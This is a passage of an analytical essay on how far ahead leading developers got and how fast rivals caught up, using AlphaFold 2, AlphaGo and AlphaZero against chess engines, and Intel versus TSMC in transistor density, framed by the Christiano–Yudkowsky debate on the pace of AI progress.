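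The weakness of this design is that the network never has to produce a shape. It can predict that A is 1 unit from B, B is 1 unit from C, and A is 5 units from C, although no three points can be arranged that way. The search then has to find a compromise, and the network doesn't learn from the resulting errors.

DeepMind discarded most of that system. AlphaFold 2 takes in the related sequences themselves rather than a summary of them. One part of the network, the Evoformer, repeatedly exchanges information between the sequences and a table of the relations between pairs of amino acids. Another part turns the result into atom positions, and the whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input. DeepMind trained all the parts together, which is called *end-to-end* training, so an error in the final shape led to adjustments in every earlier stage.

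AlQuraishi thought the use of the full sequences probably mattered most and end-to-end training second, though he was writing before DeepMind had released the details. End-to-end training wasn't new. AlQuraishi had built what he describes as the first such program for protein structure, and John Ingraham and his colleagues had built another at about the same time. Neither program could compete with the leading methods, partly because they used much less of the evolutionary evidence. AlQuraishi's entry did poorly in the 2018 contest, so other researchers had little reason to see end-to-end training as the most promising approach.

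### Staff, computers and working style

AlQuraishi estimated that hundreds of researchers in dozens of university groups were working on the problem in 2018, while DeepMind had about ten. He called the result an indictment of academic science. University groups kept their discoveries to themselves until each contest was over, so they learned from each other only once every two years. Xu's group was good at predicting distances, and Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan was good at turning rougher predictions into shapes. AlQuraishi thinks a combination of the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold, but neither group knew enough about the other's work to try it. DeepMind's team could presumably compare results all the time.

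Universities also employed few professional software engineers, because they could not match what companies paid. In a university laboratory, students and junior researchers leave after a few years and need publications under their own names. AlQuraishi notes that DeepMind's summary of its 2020 method listed 18 people as joint first authors, which would make little sense for an academic career. DeepMind's staff had little administrative work and stayed on the same problem for years. He calls this style "fast and focused" and thinks it suits problems with a clear goal and a clear score, such as protein structure prediction, but not the many parts of biology where the hard part is finding the right question. He still considers the talent of the particular people on the team more important than any of these advantages.

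DeepMind also had far more computing power. It trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which it said was roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The Baker and Zhang groups said they used about four graphics processors for a couple of weeks. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group estimates that repeating the final training run on rented machines would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that the whole project used perhaps several million dollars of computing. More computing power also let a team try more ideas, since an experiment that took the Baker group a month might take DeepMind a few hours.

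### Whether the field was crowded

In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part in CASP. The argument that crowded fields advance gradually would rule out AlphaFold 2 if it depended only on the number of people, but it also depends on money. The groups had only a few graphics processors each, which is little spending for such an obviously valuable goal, and the drug companies, which had the most to gain, had spent almost nothing on the problem. AlQuraishi compared this to a drug company suddenly beating everyone at image recognition because no technology company had bothered to work on it.

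The case is therefore weak evidence against Christiano's claim about fields where many groups invest heavily, but it counts against his expectation that valuable problems will attract investment. Biologists had regarded protein structure as a central problem for decades, the contest published a ranking every two years, and a large drug company could easily have afforded the few million dollars of computing. Yudkowsky's view that people often leave such opportunities unexploited fits this history better. A defender of Christiano could reply that the payoff to any one company was small, because cheap protein structures remove only one of many obstacles to a new drug. That may explain the neglect, but then Christiano's argument has little bearing on problems that matter greatly to science but bring in little money.

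The 2018 result showed that a well-funded machine-learning team could win. The Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu responded by entering teams in 2020, and Tencent's finished in the top ten while Baidu's finished far down the list. The university groups adopted the first AlphaFold's approach while DeepMind abandoned it, and before the 2020 contest the Baker group had a smaller program that outperformed the first AlphaFold.

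The jump from AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2 largely supports Yudkowsky's view that knowing AlphaFold 2's predecessors would not have helped anyone predict it. In 2018 AlQuraishi knew the first system well, understood the rival methods, and had built an end-to-end program himself. He warned that people were probably too optimistic, since DeepMind could enter the field only once. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80, which was still 12 points too low.

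The first AlphaFold was also the kind of worse version that Christiano expects to come first, since it predicted the same shapes less accurately, so the case is consistent with his view on this point. But it also shows that a worse version can be a poor guide to how soon the better one will follow. Extending the trend from 2016 to 2018 without considering its causes would have given a closer forecast than AlQuraishi's, but few people would have trusted a trend based on only two points.

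The lead also looked sudden partly because outsiders saw only two results, one in 2018 and one in 2020. DeepMind's engineers probably saw a series of improvements. DeepMind had used an earlier version of the new system in a special project on coronavirus proteins that CASP ran in 2020, and its engineers were testing the accuracy of the whole system every day during the contest.

### How long the lead lasted

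The first AlphaFold led for about a year, until the Baker group's program appeared between the 2018 and 2020 contests. DeepMind had explained its method at the 2018 meeting in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It was much less open in 2020, when AlQuraishi complained that its talk barely explained how the system worked.

The next eight months offer a rough test of what strong rivals could do with only a general description of DeepMind's ideas. Baker's group tried network designs based on those ideas, and in the summer of 2021 it published RoseTTAFold, which, like AlphaFold 2, goes from sequence to structure in one network. It was clearly better than every 2020 entry except AlphaFold 2, which it came close to matching. DeepMind published its full method and code at almost the same time, in July 2021. In *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), a structural bioinformatician welcomed the more than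 70 pages of answers and several thousand lines of code. About a year later, a team that included AlQuraishi released OpenFold, a version they had trained from scratch to roughly the same accuracy.

Other researchers therefore waited about eight months before they could use AlphaFold 2, and about a year and a half before they could train an equal system themselves. That delay was short compared with the capability gap, which was up to eight years of normal progress if AlQuraishi's forecast is a fair guide. Rivals caught up sooner largely because DeepMind published its method. Without publication, they would have needed perhaps two or three years in total, judging by how quickly RoseTTAFold was developed, because knowing that a solution exists, and roughly what it looks like, saves a lot of searching. This estimate is a guess based on one case.

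After 2021 the rest of the field mostly built on DeepMind's work instead of competing with it. In the 2022 contest, groups got the overall shape and the contact surfaces right for 90% of protein complexes, compared with 31% in 2020. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* attributes this largely to groups that had put AlphaFold-Multimer, DeepMind's version for complexes, into their own programs. The organisers also had to change the contest. John Moult, its chair since it began, disagreed with people who thought it was no longer necessary, and The Decoder's *CASP15 AlphaFold's success brings new challenges* describes the new kinds of problems his team set. In 2024 most of the leading entries for complexes still relied on AlphaFold 2 or its successor.

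That successor, AlphaFold 3, appeared in May 2024 and predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a description but at first withheld the code, and many scientists objected. The companies released the code for academic use that November. By then other teams had used the description to build systems of similar accuracy, so the lead this time was about six months. One of those systems, Boltz-1, came from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and companies may use it too. Boltz-2 followed in 2025 and also estimates how strongly a drug will bind.

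In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate private system for designing drugs. The company published test results but not the method, so the open groups have less to work from than they had with AlphaFold 3, and outsiders can't easily tell how far ahead the company is.

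## AlphaGo and the chess engines

AlphaFold 2 won in a field with many researchers and little money. Computer Go was in a similar position before 2015, while programmers had worked on chess intensively since the 1950s. DeepMind entered both games within about two years with closely related methods, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether earlier effort limits how far ahead a newcomer can jump.

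Both games use Elo ratings, in which a player D points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

### Go programs before and after October 2015

Go players also measure strength in stones, because a weaker player can place several on the board before the game starts. One amateur grade, or dan, is worth about one stone. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that programs had improved by about a stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In one long-running challenge against strong teenage players, the head start a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, then stayed there for three more.

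By 2012 the best Go programs played at about 4 or 5 dan, better than most hobbyists. In 2014 Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs, lost a five-game match to a 6-dan amateur. According to the notes in the University of Alberta's *computer go*, before AlphaGo the top professionals could give the top programs three handicap stones and still win.

These programs chose a move by simulating thousands of continuations from the current position. AlphaGo added two neural networks, one that suggested promising moves and one that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on records of human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. DeepMind reported in *Nature* on 27 January 2016 that a single-computer version of AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. A version spread over many computers won all its games against those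 programs and 77% against the single-computer version.

In October 2015 the larger version of AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. It won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal ones. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind kept the match secret for three months, until the paper came out. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, and in 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

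### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Later in their online debate, in September 2021, Christiano estimated how early AlphaGo had arrived. He judged the version that beat Fan Hui to be four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. At a rate of one stone a year, that put it at most a year or two ahead of schedule, and he attributed about one stone of the gain to the extra computers.

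The larger jump came in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games by playing against itself for 40 days. A forum discussion, *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), lists it at 5,185 Elo points, against about 3,600 for the best human. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play, and some more because ratings based on a program's games against its own earlier versions tend to exaggerate differences. His final guess was about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

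Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones. He thought that going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and suspected that someone had found a unit that made it look ordinary in hindsight. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. The exact size of the lead is still uncertain. One participant in the forum discussion calculated that AlphaGo Zero's rating implied a nine-stone advantage over the best human, and found even half of that hard to believe.

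Hardware accounts for much of the first jump. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's Darkforest used up to 64 graphics processors. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 on its smallest hardware to well over 3,000 on its largest. Brundage thought the smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen.

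But subtracting the effect of all AlphaGo's extra hardware before comparing its result with the old trend overcorrects, because Grace estimated that hardware had also produced about half of the earlier progress. Older programs also gained less from each further doubling of computing power, so they probably couldn't have used DeepMind's machines as well. Hardware used during play can't explain AlphaGo Zero's advantage, since it ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips. Its advantage came from training, for which DeepMind had far more computing power than any rival.

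The jump also surprised some people more than it should have. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a win over top professionals to take another decade. Brundage notes that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only a year too early. As with protein structures, a simple extrapolation did better than an expert's intuition. But it did not predict that a program would be some 1,500 points beyond the best humans nineteen months after they were first passed.

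### How long other Go programs took

Rival programs were already improving when DeepMind announced its result. Facebook's Darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks. But in June 2016, according to computer-go.info, Crazy Stone lost an even game to a 3-dan professional. Zen could beat 6-dan professionals that summer with a head start of two stones.

Attempts to copy AlphaGo made little progress at first. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, attribute this to the difficulty outsiders had in obtaining the hundreds of thousands of expert games needed to train it. AlphaGo Zero did not need these games. DeepMind did not publish its code, but described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. In 2018 Facebook trained an open version, ELF OpenGo, for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, and it beat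 top human players 20–0. Tencent's PhoenixGo won an international competition the same year.

Outsiders therefore needed two to three years after the Fan Hui match to produce publicly available superhuman programs, but probably less than a year once they had the AlphaGo Zero paper. Nobody can date the end of the lead exactly, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 and did not release it for others to play against. The computing power required also fell quickly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which needed about a fiftieth of the computing power that ELF used to train to a similar strength. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Coulom's Crazy Zero, a program of the same kind, reached superhuman strength on limited hardware.

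### Chess ratings over four decades

The Swedish Chess Computer Association ran chess programs against one another on standard machines and published ratings until 2023. Grace found that its top rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. The table compares the ratings of later leaders with a line that continues at that rate from 2005, the last year before Rybka took the lead.

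| Year | Top program | Rating | 50 points a year from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | 2,808 | 2,808 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 2,858 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 | 2,908 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | 2,958 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3,241 | 3,208 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11 | 3,406 | 3,408 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3,502 | 3,458 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3,529 | 3,508 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 | 3,558 |
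| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3,578 | 3,608 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 | 3,708 |

Rybka was largely the work of one developer, Vasik Rajlich, who released it in December 2005. By the end of 2006 it had gained 94 points over the previous leader on the Swedish list with the same hardware, equal to almost two years of normal progress. The 303-point rise in 2008 is harder to interpret, because the association introduced Deep Rybka 3 and a faster computer at the same time. The average program gained about 120 points from the faster computer, which leaves roughly 180 for Rybka itself. A second rating list, which kept the same hardware, also shows large jumps for new versions of Rybka in 2006 and 2008, while twelve other changes of leader are barely visible.

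AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the 2008 jump as about four years of progress and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The top rating hardly changed for five years after 2008, and by 2017 it was two points below the old trend line. Someone with data only from 2005 and 2017 would have no reason to suspect that one program had once been far ahead.

No program passed Deep Rybka 3's rating on the Swedish list until 2013, but the lead probably ended sooner. Grace names Houdini as the top-rated program of 2013, but it never appears among the list's year-end leaders. Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini, said it would have been much weaker without ideas from two open-source programs, Stockfish and IPPOLIT. Shared code seems to have helped rivals catch up without making the top rating rise faster, since Grace found no general acceleration that she could attribute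 to it.

### AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind published results for AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. Chess programs such as Stockfish judged positions by rules that experts had written and adjusted. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 of Google's chips generated practice games. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

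Stockfish's supporters objected to the match conditions. Pineta's forum post *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces comments by Tord Romstad, one of the program's original authors. Each side had exactly one minute a move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to think longer. DeepMind also used a year-old version and ran it with more search threads than its developers had properly tested. Others complained that Stockfish had too little memory.

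DeepMind answered most of these objections with a 1,000-game match in early 2018. As chess24 explains, each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had a stronger configuration. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, although the library helped Stockfish win more games, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

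AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the second, or about 52 points. At 50 points a year, it was one or two years ahead of the Stockfish versions it played. AlphaZero did not appear on the rating lists because DeepMind never submitted it. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) defends the straight line of chess ratings against readers who objected that the graph left AlphaZero out.

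Volunteers also rebuilt the chess version, donating computing time to Leela Chess Zero, which first beat a human grandmaster in April 2018. In February 2019, fourteen months after DeepMind's paper, it won a major competition between programs. Tanksley and Wunsch judged it equal to the best conventional chess programs.

### Neural networks in Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for judging positions, while keeping the program's fast search. The idea came from shogi programmers. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 very fast games, and about 89 points in a slower test. According to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, the full release was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor. A participant in the forum thread *SPCC* estimated that the old approach would have needed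 about three years to catch up.

This barely shows on the Swedish list, where the top rating rose by 44 points between the ends of 2019 and 2020, slightly less than in a normal year. The association's games lasted hours, while the developers' fastest tests gave each side ten seconds plus a tenth of a second a move. Longer games between very strong programs tend to end in draws, which bring the ratings closer together. That probably explains part of the difference, and may also explain why the top rating gained only 13 points in the three years after 2020.

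### Christiano's question about chess

Before giving his estimate for Go, Christiano had said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the AlphaGo jump, and attributed the jump to how little people had invested in Go. He then asked Yudkowsky to predict the graph of chess strength over time and whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump in it. Yudkowsky guessed that the slope would rise a little for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then level off, and then jump for AlphaZero. He had no strong opinion, noting that DeepMind had been trying to make a general program rather than the strongest possible chess program, and that he couldn't remember anyone saying that chess strength was rising above its trend.

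Christiano posted the Swedish ratings the next day. He said the last data point included only the first neural version of Stockfish, so he didn't know the full effect and wanted another point. The ratings from the three later years show no jump. The list can't directly test Yudkowsky's guess about Deep Blue or AlphaZero, because it included neither, but the 2018 match puts AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish at about a year of progress. Even Stockfish's own figure of 130 points is less than three years of normal progress, while Christiano's figure for Go was ten years.

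His explanation for Go is also consistent with Grace's finding that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs and university groups. AlphaZero allows an unusually close comparison between the games because it used the same algorithm and the same number of chips for each. In shogi, where programs had only recently beaten human champions, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost 8, a lead of about 400 Elo points. Its lead in chess was much smaller.

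But the games differ in more than past effort. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess ends in a draw, so a much stronger player may still draw most games and gain few points. Shogi and Go have few or no draws. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), handwritten rules also worked well in chess and shogi, while nobody found successful ones for Go, so Go programs had more to gain from learning. With only two or three games, nobody can separate the effects of these differences from the effect of investment. Rybka also fits poorly with a simple version of Christiano's account, since one programmer found several years' worth of improvement in a game people had studied for half a century.

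Neither Go nor chess had large profits depending on it, so results from these games cannot confirm Christiano's expectations for valuable industries. He did accept that progress would be extremely fast if AI that improves AI turned out to be like AlphaZero.

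## Intel, TSMC and Moore's law

Chipmaking has the large profits that Go and chess lacked. Companies have competed for decades to make smaller transistors, the tiny electrical switches on a computer chip, and the best chips have improved so steadily that the trend is called Moore's law. Individual companies have improved much less steadily. Intel was about three years ahead of its rivals in the early 2010s, but by 2020 it was behind the Taiwanese company TSMC.

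### How fast transistor counts have doubled

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who soon afterwards co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. People often quote 18 months instead, but Moore explained, in remarks reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that this figure came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was estimating computer performance. The 18-month figure also happens to fit memory chips. From the mid-1970s, their makers introduced a chip with four times the capacity about every three years, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018).

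Moore's second prediction was nearly right. The journalist Samuel Moore reports in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the number of transistors on a chip grew about 15-million-fold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 2020, which is one doubling every 2.1 years. The length and width of a transistor each shrank about a thousandfold, so roughly a million times as many fit in the same area. That is one doubling every 2.5 years, and larger chips account for most of the difference.

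Flamm measures the pace of Moore's law by the time between generations of manufacturing technology, each of which roughly doubled the number of transistors in a given area. A new generation arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, then about every two years until 2014. After that, Intel needed nearly four years or more for the next one.

Flamm uses a simple equation to explain why companies cared so much about the next generation:

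cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of working silicon × area per transistor

Each generation shrank the smallest features by 30% in both directions, so a transistor took up about half its earlier area (0.7 × 0.7). Chipmakers kept the processing cost per unit of area nearly constant, partly by moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make many chips at once. A company one generation ahead could therefore make the same chip for about half the cost, and the chip would usually be faster.

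This cost advantage has shrunk. Chipmakers last moved to larger wafers in about 2002, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) finds that the cost per transistor began to level off in about 2012. According to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, a wafer from TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020 cost 82% more than one from the previous process but held 52% more transistors, so the price per transistor rose by 20%.

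### Process nodes and transistor density

A *process node* is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then carve the pattern into the material below. A new node combines equipment, materials and methods that can make finer patterns.

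The name of a node is a length in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. Until the mid-1990s it matched two real lengths on the chip: the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the distance from one wire to the next. The name and the gate length then diverged. Transistors from the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, while those from Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates. By then the name no longer matched any important length.

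In 2017 Mark Bohr, a senior engineer at Intel, complained in TelecomTV's *Let’s clear up the node naming mess* that some companies gave a process a smaller number even when it packed in hardly any more transistors. He wanted companies to publish their transistor density, calculated from two common circuits, a small logic gate and a larger circuit that stores one bit:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the small circuit ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the large circuit ÷ its area)

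The weights approximate the mix on a typical chip. Four years later, Intel changed its process names to match its rivals' and began calling an improved version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7".

Density is a better guide than the name, but it leaves out speed, power consumption and *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A company can also choose which circuits to measure, so a difference of a few per cent between two companies means little.

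### How Intel gained and lost the lead

Intel was behind in manufacturing technology before it took the lead. It sold the first commercial DRAM, a type of memory chip, and that business drove its manufacturing technology until Intel left it in 1985. By Flamm's calculation, Intel adopted the 800 nm node in 1991, three years after the memory makers. It then caught up gradually, introducing a new node every two years while the others took three, and drew level in 1997.

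Intel's lead came from two changes to the transistor. A layer of insulation separates a transistor's gate from the current it controls, and by the early 2000s engineers had made this layer so thin that current leaked through it. In 2007, in its 45 nm process, Intel switched to a "high-k" insulator, which can be thicker and still let the gate control the current, and combined it with a metal gate. TSMC did not sell such chips in large numbers until 2011. In 2012, at 22 nm, Intel introduced the FinFET, a transistor in which the current flows through an upright fin. The gate wraps around three sides of the fin, so it shuts off the current more completely. Samsung and TSMC followed in 2015.

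These dates put Intel three or four years ahead. Intel claimed in 2017 that its 14 nm process had been about three years ahead of rival processes with similar density.

The table compares Intel's published transistor densities with Stratechery's figures for TSMC, in millions per square millimetre. The 2025 figures come from *三雄爭霸* (陳 2026), a Chinese-language commentary that gives no source for them. The table omits the processes that both firms introduced between 2020 and 2025.

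| Year | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | | 28 nm: 16.6 |
| 2012 | 22 nm: 15.3 | |
| 2014 | 14 nm: 37.5 | 20 nm: 20.9 |
| 2015 | | 16 nm: 28.9 |
| 2017 | | 10 nm: 52.5 |
| 2019 | 10 nm: 100.8 | 7 nm: 91.2 |
| 2020 | | 5 nm: 138.2 |
| 2025 | 18A: 238 | 2 nm: 313 |

In 2012 Intel was selling a type of transistor that TSMC would not offer for another three years, but Intel's process was no denser than TSMC's, so someone who followed only Moore's law would have missed the lead. Intel's lead in density began with its 14 nm process in 2014 and lasted until 2017, when TSMC's 10 nm process was about 1.4 times as dense as Intel's. Flamm reports that the industry regarded this gap as half a generation of progress.

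Intel had planned to sell 10 nm chips from about 2016. It postponed them to 2017, then to 2018, when it shipped a few, and reached volume production only in 2019. It had tried to pack transistors 2.7 times as densely as in its previous process, instead of the usual two times. Bob Swan, then its chief executive, said in 2019 that Intel had set itself more aggressive goals just as progress was becoming harder. TSMC meanwhile took two smaller steps, to 10 nm and then to 7 nm, which reached volume production in 2018. In July 2020 Intel announced that its next process was also a year behind schedule. The first chips from that process reached customers at the end of 2023.

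Intel lost its lead over TSMC in transistor density because its own progress slowed, while TSMC's average pace hardly changed. TSMC's density doubled about every 3.1 years between 2004 and 2011 and about every 2.9 years between 2011 and 2020. If Intel had launched its 10 nm process in 2016 and then only doubled its density by 2020, it would have had about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 138 million.

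The two firm trends were much more uneven than the field trend. TSMC's density rose by only a quarter between 2011 and 2014, when Intel's 14 nm process kept the record rising. Intel's density then stayed flat for five years while TSMC raised the record. Intel's 10 nm process increased its density 2.7 times, but was only about 10% denser than the best process TSMC was already selling. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, find the same unevenness over a longer period, describing six waves in Intel's density, each a tenfold rise in about six years followed by at least three years of almost no growth. Flamm describes a regular two-year cycle for much of the same history, so their result depends partly on the wave-shaped curve they fitted.

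### TSMC, Intel and Samsung in late 2026

TSMC's 2 nm process and Intel's 18A process both went into volume production in late 2025. Both replace the transistor's fin with thin sheets of silicon that the gate surrounds completely. By 陳's figures, TSMC's process is about 32% denser. That puts TSMC one to two years ahead, depending on whether density doubles every three years, as it did until 2020, or about every four, as it appears from these figures to have done since.

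Intel is ahead of TSMC in one respect, because its 18A process supplies power through wires on the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. TSMC plans to do this in its next process, A16. But Intel still struggles to turn its technology into sales to other companies. In November 2026 it announced its first outside customer for the 18A family, after what Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* calls years of missteps and low yields. Intel's next process, 14A, may also be late. 陳 gives a target of 2027 to 2028, while an analyst's assessment in Chang (2026), *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, puts it after 2030.

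Samsung was the first of the three to use a gate that surrounds the channel, in its 3 nm process of 2022, but this did not give it a lead. According to 陳, its 2 nm process has a density of 231 million transistors per square millimetre and a yield of 40–50%, against 65–75% for TSMC. A Korean news report, *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조, 2026), puts Samsung's yield close to 60%. Companies seldom publish yields, so either figure could be wrong. Qualcomm chose TSMC to make its 2026 flagship phone chips, but Tesla and other customers have booked nearly all the early 2 nm capacity of Samsung's new plant in Texas.

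### Why the record kept rising steadily

Staggered releases smoothed the record of progress, as in the five-developer example, but features of chipmaking also kept the firms close together and the whole field advancing.

Engineers usually had several ways to make progress, so a delay in one did not stop the rest. The industry had expected to adopt extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw much finer patterns, for the 65 nm node of about 2006, but did not use it in mass production until 2019. Until then, according to Communications of the ACM, chipmakers kept using the older light and drew finer patterns with it by putting liquid between the lens and the wafer and by exposing a single layer several times. New transistor designs and tighter layouts provided further gains.

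The firms also bought their equipment from the same suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost around $150 million each when TSMC adopted them. According to the OECD, a fab needs them for processes of 5 nm and below. ASML sells each improvement to TSMC, Intel and Samsung alike. Chipmakers also do much of their early research together. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) cites a survey that found nearly 200 research collaborations among twelve large firms. Firms with the same equipment can still differ in skill. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, while Intel struggled to make its 10 nm chips the same way.

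For about twenty years the industry also had a published roadmap of what each coming node would require. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored the roadmap in the early 1990s, and it later became international. It let makers of machines, chemicals and design software aim to be ready at the same time. Flamm thinks this coordination probably shortened the gap between nodes from three years to two. It would also have been hard for one firm to move far ahead of the roadmap, because its suppliers would not have had the tools ready. Moore's law became partly a target. In 2002 Intel's chief executive described it as "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into", according to the Computer History Museum.

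The roadmap's organisers released their last official edition in 2012, and it was incomplete. The three remaining firms increasingly follow their own paths, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC*. Density has risen more slowly since 2020, but these figures don't show how much of the slowdown comes from lost coordination and how much from harder physics.

Customers also helped by moving to whichever firm was ahead. Many companies design chips but pay a contract manufacturer, or *foundry*, to make them. Intel's rival AMD, for example, moved its main processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019, so computer buyers could still get better chips while Intel was stuck. These moves also gave the leader more money for its next node.

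Customers can't switch manufacturers quickly, though. Companies finalise most chip designs one to three years in advance, according to an analysis quoted by Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*, and this left TSMC as almost the only supplier of 3 nm chips for a time. Delivery times for these chips had passed a year by June 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year*). Such shortages can help TSMC's rivals. Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer in December 2026 (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

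### How much a lead of one node was worth

Intel's losses were clearest in server processors. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales, put AMD's share of this market at about 3% at the end of 2018, before AMD moved to TSMC's 7 nm process, and about 23% at the end of 2023. Over those five years, TSMC's best process was usually about one node ahead of Intel's. That lead explains only part of AMD's gain, because AMD had also redesigned its processors and given them more cores than Intel's. Even with both advantages, AMD gained only about four percentage points a year, and Intel still supplied more than three-quarters of the market at the end of 2023.

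The difference between foundries is much larger. *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a Counterpoint Research estimate that TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and Samsung 6.4%. TSMC's foundry revenue was therefore nearly twelve times that of Samsung, which was only a year or two behind in density. These figures include chips from older nodes and also reflect TSMC's long record of reliable delivery. But a customer has little reason to have its most important chip made by the second-best foundry while the leader has capacity for the order.

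### Why fewer firms remain at the front

In 2001, 18 companies could make chips at 130 nm, then the leading edge, according to a count cited in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts 25 companies with a leading-edge fab in 2002–2003, perhaps because more firms had reached the node by then. By 2014–2016, when the newest nodes were 14 and 16 nm, only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries were left. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018, leaving three.

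Thompson and Spanuth attribute this mainly to cost. The investment needed for a leading-edge fab rose 11% a year over 25 years, or about 13% including process development, while chip sales grew only about 5% a year. A firm with a constant market share would therefore have had to spend a growing fraction of its revenue on each new node, with that fraction doubling in a little over nine years.

Firms could avoid this only by winning customers from other firms. If 25 equal firms become four, the average share rises from 4% to 25%, which Thompson and Spanuth put at 14% a year. Together with market growth, that is enough to cover the rising cost. But the firms weren't equal, and Intel was already so large that it had fewer customers left to win. Each time a firm dropped out, it helped the remaining firms pay for one more node, but the node after that was more expensive again. Rough figures on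 TechPowerUp put a 90 nm fab at $2.4 billion and a 5 nm one at up to $16 billion, which also works out at about 13% a year between 2004 and 2020. A single mistake can also wipe out the return on such an investment, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing*.

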